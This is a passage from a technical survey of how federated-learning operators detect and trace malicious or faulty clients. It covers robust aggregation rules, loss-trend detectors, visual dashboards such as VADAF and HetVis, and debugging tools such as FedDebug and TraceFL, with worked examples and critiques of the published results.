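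FLTrust held up best, but unlike the other rules, it requires the server to have a small, clean dataset of its own. The server trains on this dataset and weights each client according to the angle between the client's update and its own. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the weight is zero. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a server to have data that resemble the clients'.

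Standard remedies don't reliably fix the problem either. *ProDiGy* (2025) compared robust rules on small photographs with ten clients, three of them malicious. Letting clients take several steps between averages or smooth their updates over time made the rules more robust when the data was evenly mixed, but neither change helped consistently when it was skewed. ProDiGy's own rule, which scores updates by closeness and dissimilarity, did better than the others but still lost accuracy.

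### ASMR: angles without a preset number of bad clients

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, tried to free the operator from guessing how many clients are bad. Their method looks at one round at a time:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of client models.
2. Average each client's distances to the others. The inverse of that average is the client's *density*, which is high for a client with many close neighbours.
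3. Divide the average density of the other clients by the client's own density to get its *outlier factor*.
4. Sort the clients by outlier factor, find the largest gap, and exclude every client above it.

For example, suppose four clients are 0.1 apart from one another and a fifth is 0.9 from each of them. The first four each have a density of 3.33 and an outlier factor of 0.83. The fifth has a density of 1.11 and an outlier factor of 3, so the server excludes it.

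Konstantin and colleagues tested this with ten clients, three of them bad, learning to classify images of colorectal tissue into nine types over twelve rounds. In separate experiments, the bad clients added noise to their models, reversed the direction of their updates, or trained on images with simulated blood cells and grease spots. ASMR found every bad model of each kind and wrongly excluded at most 0.1% of the honest ones. When the three kinds occurred together, it found 95.6% of the bad models and wrongly excluded 0.6% of the honest ones.

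Multi-Krum did as well as ASMR or slightly better when it was set to exclude the right number of bad clients. ASMR did better when that number varied from round to round. In a second set of experiments, four clients each had a 75% chance of misbehaving in any round, while Multi-Krum always excluded three. When the misbehaving clients sent reversed updates, the final model reached 93.1% accuracy with ASMR and 13.8% with Multi-Krum, which sometimes let a bad model through.

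Neither set of experiments shows how ASMR would treat an unusual honest client, because the data were split evenly and at random. Konstantin and colleagues call for tests on more varied data. The rule for choosing the cut-off is also a concern because there is always a largest gap, so the server excludes at least one client in every round, even if all of them are honest. The experiments hardly tested rounds in which every client behaved well, since all four unreliable clients would do so in only about one round in 256.

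### FLDetector: comparing a client with its own past

A client with unusual data may still behave predictably. FLDetector, a method from 2022, uses this by predicting each client's next update from earlier rounds. It estimates how updates change when the global model changes, and adds that expected change to the client's last update:

$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $g_{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, and $H$ is the estimated rate of change. The server flags a client if its updates are inconsistent with the predictions over several rounds.

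Hospital A from the first section sent +3 when the global model was at 4 days and +2.7 when it was at 4.6. Its update fell by 0.3 while the model rose by 0.6, so the rate is −0.5. When the model reaches 4.9, the predicted update is 2.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.55. The hospital sends exactly that, so its long average stay does not count against it.

Unfortunately, a client with a steady fault sends updates that are just as predictable. In this simple model, FLDetector would never flag the hospital in the previous section whose software added 10 days to every recorded stay. It is better suited to detecting clients that change what they send to steer the model. Like any method that compares a client with its past, it also suits hospitals better than phones.

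The original experiments with FLDetector, on three benchmark datasets, reported accurate detection of several model-poisoning attacks. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to detect malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data making honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart.

Dou and colleagues ran a larger test, with 100 to 400 clients and five image datasets. In four of the datasets, about half of each class went to one group of clients and the rest was spread over the other groups. The fifth, a set of handwritten characters, was naturally uneven. With no attackers, FLDetector classified only 52% to 68% of the clients correctly, so in a typical round it flagged between a third and a half of the honest clients. The finished model was 2 percentage points behind that of the best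 method in the test on digits, and 13 points behind on the dataset with the most clients.

When 30% of the clients were malicious, FLDetector's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. It classified 79% to 99% of clients correctly against an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean, and 75% to 85% against an attacker who knew all the clients' models and the server's rule. The lower figures are poor, because a detector that never flagged anyone would score 70%. FLDetector scored exactly that on one dataset under a mixture of two attacks. The paper also gives rates for false alarms and missed attackers, but they match these accuracies only if the two headings are swapped, so the accuracies are safer to rely on.

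Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, also use a client's history, but try to separate malicious clients from unreliable ones. They report success when up to 47.5% of clients are malicious and 10% are unreliable.

### Can the operator trust a reported loss?

Updates can have millions of parameters, while a loss is a single number. Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose to watch only the losses that clients report. The server computes how much each client's loss $\ell$ has changed since the previous round:

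$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning, or below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client is not really training. A flagged client keeps taking part with a reduced weight. A counter keeps the weight low for a fixed number of rounds after the client was last flagged, so that an attacker cannot regain full influence by behaving well for one round.

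The experiment used five clients with non-IID handwritten digits, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84% with the method and 41% with federated averaging. This comparison is hard to interpret because the only attack that Bhaskar and colleagues describe is a client altering the loss it reports, and federated averaging does not use reported losses. A false loss alone could not have lowered federated averaging's accuracy to 41%, and the paper doesn't explain what did. It also doesn't give detection rates, false alarm rates or threshold values.

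A more serious attacker would do the opposite and report a normal loss while sending a damaged model. This is easy, because the attacker can train a second model honestly and report its loss. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this case, but an example with invented thresholds shows what could happen.

Suppose five clients have equal weights and losses of about 0.5. One sends a damaged model and reports a loss of 0.48. As with the mislabelled X-rays in the first section, the damage reaches the other clients through the global model. In the next round their losses rise to 0.8, a change of 60%, while the attacker reports 0.46, a change of about 4%. If the upper threshold is 50%, the server flags all four honest clients but not the attacker. If flagged clients keep a fifth of their weight, the attacker's share of the average rises from 20% to 1/1.8, or about 56%.

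Honest clients can also trigger the lower threshold. A hospital with many rare cases may have a loss that stops falling while it is still high, and the server would treat the hospital as a client that isn't training.

The server can avoid these problems by measuring the losses itself. In *FedGreed* (2025), the server runs every client's model on its own trusted dataset and builds the global model from those with low losses. A client can get a low loss only by sending a model that performs well on that data. FedGreed was designed for strongly skewed data and does not require knowing the number of attackers, and its experiments included federations in which up to 80% of clients were malicious. It does require a trusted dataset, which must include rare cases, like any other test set.

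Dou and colleagues try to get the same protection without any real data. In each of the first 25 to 30 rounds of their method, SafeFL, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages only the largest group, and saves the global model. It then creates 100 artificial examples such that training on them moves one saved model towards the model saved 15 rounds later. In every later round, it measures each client's loss on these examples, groups the clients by loss, and keeps the largest group.

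In the test where FLDetector did badly, the better of two versions of SafeFL classified 98% to 100% of clients correctly with no attackers and 94% to 100% under six kinds of attack. These are the best results here for a method that uses only what clients send, although they come from its designers. SafeFL still depends on the largest group of clients being honest and representative. If a children's hospital falls outside that group in the early rounds, the saved models never include what was learned from its patients, and the server will later test the hospital on artificial examples that leave out what makes those patients different.

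## What do visual tools show a human operator?

Automatic tests flag clients or change their weights. Visual tools use many of the same numbers but leave the decision to a person, who may have information the server lacks, such as that one hospital treats only children. *Multi-Agent Visualization for Explaining Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2019) presented an early example, a demonstration system for teaching how the training works. Its charts suited only a handful of clients, and later tools were designed to handle more.

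### VADAF: from a round to a client to its model

Meng, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *VADAF*, designed a dashboard for finding abnormal clients and working out what is wrong with them. It has four linked views, so a selection in one changes what the others display. An operator can work through them in this order:

1. The *Main View* starts with a line chart of the average loss and accuracy over the whole run. Selecting part of the chart brings up box plots of the clients' losses and accuracies in each round, with outliers as separate points. Selecting a suspicious round brings up a grid with one small square per client, where a blue border marks an unusual loss and a red border an unusual accuracy.
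2. The *Projection View* is a map of that round. The server's averaged model sits in the centre and each client's model is a dot, with similar models close together. A dot is orange if its distance from the averaged model fails a test that uses the median absolute deviation, and green if it passes.
3. The *Client View* plots one client's accuracy, loss and amount of data over the rounds it has joined.
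4. The *Model View* compares that client's model with the server's, parameter by parameter, and draws larger differences as darker bars. It also has a confusion matrix, a table of which classes the model mistakes for which. To produce it, the server runs the client's model on test images of its own.

The grid in the Main View groups clients by how many rounds they have joined. This helps the operator avoid mistaking a newcomer for an attacker, since a newcomer's model may differ only because it has had less training.

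### What VADAF found and missed

Meng and colleagues ran two sets of tests. In the first, 3,383 simulated clients each held one person's handwritten digits, and 100 randomly chosen clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The second split 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset among 500 clients at an alpha of 0.9, and 50 clients took part in each of 80 rounds.

| Task | What the client did | Result of the distance test |
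|---|---|---|
| Digits | Reversed the signs of its update | Found every time |
| Digits | Added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.01 | Found every time |
| Digits | Added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less | Not reliably found |
| Digits | Trained honestly on slanted or incomplete digits | Flagged in several cases |
| Photographs | Shuffled all or half of its labels | Found more often as training went on |
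| Photographs | Planted a backdoor | Found more often as training went on |
| Photographs | Relabelled one class as another | Missed |

Missing the noise mattered little, because noise that small did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Missing the relabelling is more worrying, because this attack is meant to change the model's answers on one class and leave the rest unchanged. An average client had only 100 photographs, about ten from each class, so the false labels hardly changed its model. However, only two clients carried out this attack, one by labelling planes as birds and the other by labelling cats as dogs.

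An operator needed the map to find the attackers in the digit test. They altered their models after training, so the losses and accuracies they reported looked normal and the box plots did not reveal them. Meng and colleagues add that reported losses can also fail to reveal a client with bad data, because a large network may memorise the wrong labels.

The honest clients with odd handwriting turned up in a run without attackers. One of them had joined many rounds, but in round 94 its model was still far from the server's. To find out why, Meng and colleagues looked at its training images, which a real operator could not see. An operator with suitable test images could still have used the confusion matrix to tell these clients from attackers, because their models classified the test images much better than the attackers' models did.

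Meng and colleagues do not report how often the test flags honest clients, but their assumptions allow an estimate. They assume the distances follow a half-normal curve, the right-hand half of a bell curve, and flag a client whose distance exceeds the median by more than 3 × 0.8676 times the median absolute deviation. About 8.7% of honest clients would lie beyond that cut-off, or roughly nine false alarms per round with 100 honest clients. Real distances may not follow the curve, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

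An operator cannot tell from the map whether an alarm is false, because the map and the test use the same distances. Meng and colleagues say that the map verifies the test, since the flagged dots lie far from the centre, but the two would agree even if every flagged client were honest.

### HFLens: comparing clients across rounds

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) introduced HFLens in *Inspecting the Running Process of Horizontal Federated Learning via Visual Analytics*. HFLens is a visual tool for the usual kind of federated learning, in which clients hold the same type of record about different people. The researchers considered earlier dashboards too shallow for investigating odd behaviour or judging how much each client contributed.

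HFLens allows comparisons at three levels. An overview shows which clients took part over the whole run. The operator can also select particular rounds and compare the clients' metrics in them side by side. Finally, a map shows one dot per client per round, whereas VADAF's map covers only a single round. If a hospital's dots lie apart from the other clients' but close to one another, its data may be unusual but stable. If their position suddenly changes between rounds, something probably changed at the hospital.

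Another view ranks the clients by contribution and shows how each client's rankings are distributed. A client that always ranks in the middle and one that alternates between first and last can have the same average rank, but their distributions look different. The rankings are only as reliable as the contribution scores they are based on, and a later section covers the problems with those scores.

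### HetVis: the view from one client

HetVis is for an analyst who works at one of the clients, such as a hospital's own data scientist. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *HetVis*, wanted to help such an analyst find out how the hospital's data differ from everyone else's without seeing anyone else's data. The method relies on the fact that a model's answers depend on what it learned from:

1. The client trains a second model, with the same design as the global model, on its own data alone.
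2. It runs both models on the same inputs and keeps those that they label differently.
3. It groups these disputed inputs into clusters, so that the analyst can look for something they have in common.
4. The analyst marks suspicious clusters and checks in later rounds whether the disagreement has gone away.

The inputs include the client's own data and two artificial sets meant to cover cases that the client has few or no examples of. To make the artificial sets, HetVis finds the main ways the data vary, samples evenly across that range, and converts the samples back into images or table rows. If a pixel comes out at 260 when the maximum is 255, HetVis sets it to 255.

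Artificial inputs have no correct labels, so an analyst can use them to see that the two models disagree but not which is right. Wang and colleagues say the analyst would have to collect real examples to find out. Because the artificial inputs follow the patterns of variation in the client's own data, they may also miss differences that nothing in those data indicates.

The clustering uses a special measure of distance. Ordinary distance tends to split similar cases into many tiny groups, so HetVis uses ranks:

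$$d_R(j,k) = r_j(k) \times r_k(j)$$

Here $r_j(k)$ is the rank of $k$ among the inputs closest to $j$, so it is 2 if $k$ is second-closest. If $k$ is second-closest to $j$ and $j$ is third-closest to $k$, their distance is 2 × 3 = 6. If another ten inputs, all undisputed, were closer to each of them than they are to each other, their distance would be 12 × 13 = 156, and HetVis would be less likely to put them in the same cluster.

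In one case study, two clients trained a model to recognise whether people in photographs wore masks. After 90 rounds, the global model and one client's own model disagreed on 547 of that client's images. The analysts looked at three clusters in which the global model's predictions all contradicted the client's labels. Two contained masks with unusual patterns. The third contained seven pictures of a person holding a banana over their mouth, which the client had mislabelled as masks.

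By round 200, the global model recognised most of the patterned masks, but it had also begun to classify a banana as a mask, so the client's mistake had apparently spread to it. At round 90, rare data and wrong labels had each produced a cluster with an accuracy of zero, and the analysts could tell them apart only by looking at the pictures. A hospital can check its own data this way, but the operator of the server can't see that data.

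In another case study, each of four clients lacked one of four types of vehicle, and the client under study had no images of ships. At round 25, the global model and the client's own model disagreed on 955 of the client's images. The global model was wrong on 90% of them and labeled 425 of them as ships. At round 200, it still labeled 162 of the client's images as ships, mostly planes against a blue background. But it had become better than the client's own model at distinguishing planes, cars and trucks. When the models disagreed and the global model predicted one of those three, it was right 157 times and wrong 36 times. A client that looked only at the images mislabeled as ships might have left the federation even though it was benefiting from it.

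HetVis doesn't identify which other client is responsible for a difference. In the mask example there was only one other client, but in a federation of fifty hospitals the analyst would have to ask the operator. Disagreements also don't always come from differences in the data. One researcher who tried HetVis noticed that the models tended to disagree on images near the boundary between two classes, which are hard for any model.

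### The dashboards that come with federated software

People who run federations mostly have more ordinary dashboards, many of which come with the training software. FATEBoard, for example, is the built-in dashboard of FATE, an open-source platform. According to FATE's documentation, it lists past and current jobs and shows the parts of each job in a diagram, with green for parts that succeeded and red for those that failed. Clicking on a part brings up its settings, outputs and logs. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out in *Visual Analysis of Heterogeneous Text Data based on Federated Learning* that FATEBoard can't analyse client-side faults in detail.

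*FedMon* (Symeonides, Trihinas and Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a monitoring toolkit that records much more about each client. NVIDIA's *Monitoring* guide for its FLARE software distinguishes system health from training progress and covers only system health. *Flower Hub* (2026) describes a platform for comparing federated methods that makes a similar distinction, but lets the author of each test choose which training measurements to report.

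| Tool | Computers and network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FATEBoard | Job status and logs | Evaluation results |
| FedMon | Processor, memory and network use, every five seconds by default | Accuracy, loss, time taken and amount of data |
| FLARE's system monitoring | Job events, resource use and network statistics | None |
| Flower Hub | Response times, communication costs and memory use | Chosen by the author of the test, such as accuracy for each class |

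FLARE users can add training metrics with other software. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), five client sites sent their training metrics to MLflow, a general program for tracking machine-learning experiments.

These records are useful because many failures have nothing to do with data. *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, which draws on experience with hospitals, mentions sites going offline, nightly backups that interrupted training, and mismatched graphics drivers. A dashboard that shows memory use and response times can help an operator find such faults, but not mislabelled X-rays, which take just as long to process as correctly labelled ones.

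Symeonides and colleagues argue that operators need to know about drift and skew in the data, bias in the model, and each client's contribution, but their list of what FedMon records includes none of these. The server could add some useful signals without seeing any client data. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal* (2026), a study of dental X-rays from different sources, suggests tracking each client's losses, the size of its updates, and how consistent those updates are from round to round.

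Even basic records are hard to put together when several organisations run the computers. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) explains that each research facility monitors only its own jobs, while the federated software logs only its own events. As a result, nobody can reconstruct the whole run or say for certain where a failure began. The developers of the APPFL software built HiveWatch to collect this information. The *HiveWatch* documentation describes a live map that an operator can replay later, showing rounds, client updates and communication overhead.

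### Site 48: wrong labels in a real hospital federation

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* describes the best-documented case of monitoring that exposed a faulty participant. Hospitals trained a model to outline tumours on scans, and the project's staff tracked the global model's scores on held-back scans.

Some hospitals had made mistakes in the reference outlines, which served as the correct answers. The staff noticed mistakes bad enough to affect the whole federation's score and could correct them during training. They found subtler mistakes only after training, by looking for hospitals where the global model scored unusually low.

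Site 48 was one such hospital. The model's scores there were significantly different from the federation's average for all three tumour regions, and they suggested that the model was learning nothing from the site's data. Its performance elsewhere did not suffer, so the average score did not reveal the problem. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that failures affecting a few clients may not appear in global measurements.

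A simple chart with one line per hospital could have drawn attention to Site 48 before training ended. It could not have shown why the site's score was low, though, because wrong outlines and unusual tumours can both lower it. Someone has to look at the scans to tell which is the cause.

In the radiology project, too, staff could identify bad data only because the model did worse at particular hospitals. They then had to inspect the data by hand to find invalid scans that automatic checks had missed, which required the hospital's cooperation. In both projects, the useful signal was the model's score at each site, which is much simpler than anything in VADAF or HFLens.

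*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes three hospitals that trained a model together for 50 rounds. Its charts show each hospital's losses and scores. Extra rounds improved the model at some hospitals but made it worse at others. The system saved only the final round's model, so nobody could later compare the models from the rounds where the hospitals' results began to diverge.

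### What happens with thousands of clients?

VADAF's tests included thousands of clients, but the operator saw only 100 at a time. Over 100 rounds, the grid would have 10,000 squares. If 8.7% of them were false alarms, as in the estimate above, the operator would have about 870 to investigate. The box plots help the operator choose where to start, but they don't reveal attackers who report normal losses.

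The Client View also becomes less useful as the federation grows. If 100 of 3,383 clients take part in each of 100 rounds, the average client's history has only about three points, and about one client in twenty has no history. If ten hospitals took part in every round, the same chart would have 100 points for each.

An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the 1.5 million users of Google's keyboard model would need about two years of full-time work. VADAF could not have displayed those users' data, because it works only without encryption and needs a stored copy of the clients' models. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that storing these models is a privacy risk and suggest keeping only the pictures of the parameter differences.

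Large models cause a similar problem. For the photographs, Meng and colleagues stored only the network's last layer (40,970 parameters) because the whole network was too big, so a change confined to earlier layers would not appear on the map. HetVis avoids the problem of many clients by showing one at a time, but Wang and colleagues say that it works poorly on data with thousands of dimensions or many classes.

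### Visual tools since 2025

Visualisation remains a small part of the field. Vicente and colleagues' 2025 survey of federated learning gave it a short subsection that named only HetVis and a tool for examining privacy risks. Several new tools have appeared since.

In *FedCare*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) focus particularly on unintentional failures, such as those caused by non-IID data, which they consider more common and harder to handle than attacks. During training, their FedCare tool combines several detection methods to judge whether a failure is malicious, shows how it affects the global model, identifies groups of clients that behave alike, and recommends a defence. According to a press release from Frontiers Journals (2026), training was faster and the model more accurate with FedCare in both of the paper's case studies.

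*FACDVis* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for federations in which most clients may be abnormal, where VADAF's test and many automatic tests fail. The tool first searches the record of the models' performance for suspicious clients and rounds, then examines how the clients behave, and finally compares their parameters to identify the type of attack. In a test with 100 clients, 80 of them abnormal, it recognised an average of 94% of those 80 across five kinds of attack. The lowest rate was 87.5%, for relabelled data and for noise added to the model.

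Those figures appear to be shares of the 80 abnormal clients, since 87.5% is exactly 70 out of 80. If so, they don't measure how many of the 20 normal clients FACDVis wrongly flagged as abnormal, and a tool that flagged every client would score 100%.

Other new tools serve narrower purposes. *Federated Learning Playground* (2026) is a browser-based simulator in which students can change the alpha or make clients drop out and watch the spread of losses. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows signed evidence about each participant's data and conduct instead of the data themselves. Its demonstration had two participants, and its trust scores did not yet affect who took part or how much weight each participant had.

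### Do people understand more with these tools?

The evidence is thin and comes almost entirely from the tools' designers. Meng and colleagues interviewed a professor of machine learning and two doctoral students while they used VADAF on the digit data. All three found it useful. One wanted the detection method to remove abnormal clients automatically, which would take the human out of the decision. Another thought the Client View was unsuitable for real federations for privacy reasons.

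Wang and colleagues interviewed three researchers for about an hour each. They gave a demonstration, then let the researchers explore the paper's three case studies. The researchers said that HetVis helped them form better hypotheses about differences in the data, but they disagreed about which of its two methods for finding important features was more useful. The paper's "comparative study" compares two ways of clustering images and involves no users. On 208 disputed digits, Wang and colleagues' method put 45 printed-style ones in a single cluster, while the ordinary method produced no cluster larger than six.

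HFLens and FedCare likewise rely on case studies and expert opinion, though FedCare's designers also ran a quantitative experiment. The press release calls FedCare's interface more reliable and safer than fully automatic methods, but it reports improvements in training speed and model accuracy, not in how well people understood the clients.

Fang and colleagues came closest to measuring users' understanding. They asked six people to use FACDVis to identify the abnormal clients, the rounds in which those clients attacked, and the type of attack. All six found the right clients and rounds, but only two named all four types of attack: free-riding (sending back a model without doing the training), backdoors, noisy data and relabelling. One named two types, and the other three recognised only free-riding.

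The test of six participants had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the pictures helped. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study that gives one group of operators a visual tool and another group only a list of flagged clients, then counts how many faulty clients each group keeps and how many honest ones it removes.

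## Can a fault be traced by looking inside the clients' models?

Comparing parameters shows that two clients' models differ, but not what effect the difference has. An operator who can run the models can give them all the same input and compare how each one processes it.

### Neuron activations

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's *activation*, which becomes an input to the next layer.

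A neuron with weights of 2 and −1 is active for inputs of 3 and 4, because 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. It is inactive for inputs of 1 and 4, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Different inputs activate different neurons, so the pattern of active neurons records how the network handled an input.

Clients' patterns are comparable because their models have the same design and start each round from the same parameters.

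### Replaying a round with FedDebug

FedDebug, which Gill and colleagues introduced in 2023, is for an operator who knows that something has gone wrong but has no test data. It adapts the debugger, a standard tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect it step by step. Pausing a federation would leave the clients idle, so FedDebug records each round on the server and recreates it in a simulation while the real training continues.

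The operator sets a breakpoint at, say, round 20, and can then move backwards or forwards through the recorded rounds. Stepping into a round shows the global model as the server adds each client to the average. In the example of the mislabelled X-rays, an operator who sees high losses could step back and find that the global model began to get worse in round 8.

Recording lengthened the averaging step by about 48%, but averaging is so quick that the added time was only 1.2% of a round's training time. The bigger drawback is weaker privacy, because the server has to keep every client's model from every round the operator may want to revisit. Google's phone system could not do this because it stores nothing until it has combined the updates.

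### Finding the client that does not fit

Once the operator has chosen a suspicious round, FedDebug looks for the client responsible:

1. It generates random images of the right size. They look like noise and have no correct label.
2. It keeps an image if at least five clients' models give it the same label and that exact group of clients has not already agreed on an earlier image. By default it collects ten images.
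3. It runs every client's model on each image and notes which neurons have an activation above 0.003.
4. It leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the others. The suspect is the client whose removal leaves the largest overlap.

The second step works like choosing software tests that cover as much of a program as possible with few inputs. Here is the fourth step for four clients and six neurons:

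| Client | Active neurons | Neurons active in all the other clients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| D | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

Without D, the remaining clients share three active neurons. Without any of the others, they share only one, so FedDebug names D.

The calculation always singles out a client, even if none is faulty, and doesn't show why that client differs. Client D may have wrong labels, or it may be a children's hospital. FedDebug therefore makes most sense when the operator already has evidence of damage.

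To find several faulty clients, FedDebug removes the one it has identified and runs again. But two faulty clients can make each other harder to find. If C were also faulty and activated neurons 1, 4 and 5, the overlap would be one neuron whichever client was left out. Exact ties are unlikely in a network with thousands of neurons, but a second faulty client still weakens the signal.

After finding the faulty client, the operator can use FedDebug's "fix and replay" function, which removes the client from the problematic round, recalculates the global model and resumes training from there. It also bars the client from later rounds unless the operator decides otherwise. The repair can be incomplete because the other clients computed their later updates from a damaged global model, and Gill and colleagues acknowledge that clients may no longer have the data they used in those rounds.

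### FedDebug's original results

Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug on small photographs and handwritten digits with three types of network. With one faulty client among 10, 30 or 50, it identified that client on every test image in all 36 set-ups. The search took about 2.1% of a round's training time on average.

With two to seven faulty clients, it averaged 90.3%. Most of the failures came from one combination of network and federation size:

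| Network | 30 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97% to 100% | 50% to 80% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

These percentages must be the share of faulty clients found. Each set-up used ten test images, so the share of images on which FedDebug found every faulty client would always be a multiple of 10%, and many of the results are not. If FedDebug removed as many clients as were faulty, it removed one non-faulty client for each faulty one it missed. With seven faulty clients among 50, using ResNet-50 on photographs, the result was 57%, which would mean it removed four faulty clients and three non-faulty ones.

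Gill and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to each client having less data when a dataset is split among more clients. In a larger test with two faulty clients among 400, the success rate fell to 75%.

In all these tests, every label at a faulty client was wrong. Gill and colleagues chose such an extreme fault because milder ones hardly affected the global model. With ten clients, the model's accuracy was 73.8% when no labels were wrong, 71.1% when 60% of one client's labels were wrong, and 57% when nearly all of that client's labels were wrong. The choice is fair for a tool used after an operator notices damage, but few hospitals will have mislabelled all their data. When 40% of the labels were wrong, FedDebug identified the faulty client about 58% of the time with DenseNet and 87.5% with ResNet, compared with 10% for guessing.

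The activation threshold also matters. Gill and colleagues chose 0.003 after trying several values in federations of 30 clients, five of them known to be faulty. The average success rate was 100% at that threshold and 73.5% at 0.5. An operator with a different kind of model may need a different threshold and will not have known faulty clients to tune it on.

FedDebug scored 100% on both IID and non-IID data when there was one faulty client. However, the non-IID tests mainly varied how much data each client had and assigned classes at random. They did not include clients that specialised in particular classes, so they provide little evidence of how FedDebug would handle a client such as a children's hospital.

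### TraceFL: dividing one answer among the clients

Sometimes the first sign of a fault is a single wrong answer, such as the global model labelling tumour tissue as fat. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2025) starts from one such answer and works out which client contributed most to it.

The method relies on the way the server builds the global model. Each weight in the global model is a weighted average of the clients' weights. The sum that a neuron computes before its activation function therefore splits exactly into one part per client. TraceFL multiplies each part by the neuron's influence on the answer:

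$$t_k = c \; p_k \sum_i w_k^i z^i$$

Here $w_k^i$ is client $k$'s $i$-th weight for the neuron, $z^i$ is the neuron's $i$-th input in the global model, and $p_k$ is the client's share of the training examples. The influence $c$ is the rate at which the model's score for its answer changes as the neuron's output increases.

Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1, and its influence is 0.5.

| | Client A | Client B |
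|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weights | 1 and 0 | 2 and 4 |
| Inputs times weights, added up | 2 | 8 |
| Part of the neuron's output | 1.5 | 2 |
| Part multiplied by influence | 0.75 | 1 |

The global model's weights for this neuron are 1.25 and 1, so its output is 1.25 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.5, the sum of 1.5 from client A and 2 from client B. B contributed more to the answer than A, although it has only a quarter of the data. If the influence were −0.5, the neuron would count against the answer, and B would have contributed more than A to that effect.

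TraceFL adds up these numbers over the whole network, giving later layers more weight, and converts each client's total into a share of 100%. If the network had only this neuron, A would get 44% and B 56%. The ranking is more meaningful than the percentages, because the conversion uses an exponential formula that makes the shares depend on the scale of the totals. Doubling both totals would change the shares to 38% and 62%, even though B's total would still be a third larger than A's.

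The formula also divides credit for an answer only among the clients in the latest round. Suppose one hospital has all the images of mucus and takes part in round 9 but not in round 10. The global model may still recognise mucus after round 10, because every client started that round from a model that had already learned to. TraceFL would have to credit one of the hospitals that took part in round 10. This is a minor problem if the same hospitals join every round, but a serious one if the clients are phones, because different phones join each round.

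### What does 99% accuracy mean?

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on two medical image datasets, two standard image datasets and two text datasets, using four types of network. Most tests had at least 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round and the data split among clients using a Dirichlet alpha of 0.3. When the global model's answer was correct, TraceFL succeeded about 99% of the time.

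A trace counted as correct if the client that TraceFL ranked first had training examples with the label that the global model predicted. If the model predicted "mucus", for example, the top-ranked hospital had to have images of mucus. This test is easy when many clients have the label. If seven of ten hospitals have at least one such image, a random choice succeeds 70% of the time. The test also treats choosing a hospital with one such image the same as choosing one with a thousand.

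Luck explains less of the result when data are very skewed, because fewer clients have each label. TraceFL averaged 99.8% across tests with alphas from 0.1 to 1, which suggests that it finds relevant clients. That would help an operator decide which hospital's records to check first. The tests don't show that TraceFL correctly measures how much each client contributed, and they cover only individual answers. Shapley values, which a later section explains, are meant to measure a client's contribution to the model as a whole.

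### FedDebug under label skew

The TraceFL paper tested FedDebug again, this time with label skew. In each test, one of ten clients had a particular class mislabelled. In the colon images, for example, the faulty hospital labelled cancer-associated tissue as fat. The tools had to find the client responsible for the global model's resulting mistakes.

| Images | FedDebug, alpha 0.3 | Alpha 0.7 | Alpha 1.0 |
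|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal scans | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% |
| Small photographs | 20% | 11.3% | 22% |
| Handwritten digits | 14% | 86% | 36% |

FedDebug averaged about 32%, compared with 100% for a single faulty client in the original paper. TraceFL scored 100% in all twelve set-ups. Where FedDebug scored zero, it did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 10% of the time. It must have consistently named honest clients in those set-ups, probably because clients with unusual mixtures of classes looked stranger than the faulty one.

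Label skew may not be the only cause of the drop. In the original tests, the faulty client had every label wrong, while here it had only one class mislabeled, and FedDebug had already done worse with milder faults. On the medical images, FedDebug's success rose steadily as the skew decreased, which suggests that skew was an important cause there. The results for photographs and digits show no such pattern.

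Gill and colleagues say that the tools address different problems. FedDebug looks for a client whose model behaves abnormally, while TraceFL explains a particular answer. TraceFL also had more information. It analysed an input that the global model had got wrong, whereas FedDebug used random noise, which may never activate the neurons that confuse cancer tissue with fat. An operator who does not know of a wrong answer could not use TraceFL this way.

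The comparison undermines the idea that FedDebug can find faulty clients under every realistic data distribution. The same three researchers designed both tools, and the newer paper describes FedDebug as suited mainly to IID data.

### Comparing how models group inputs

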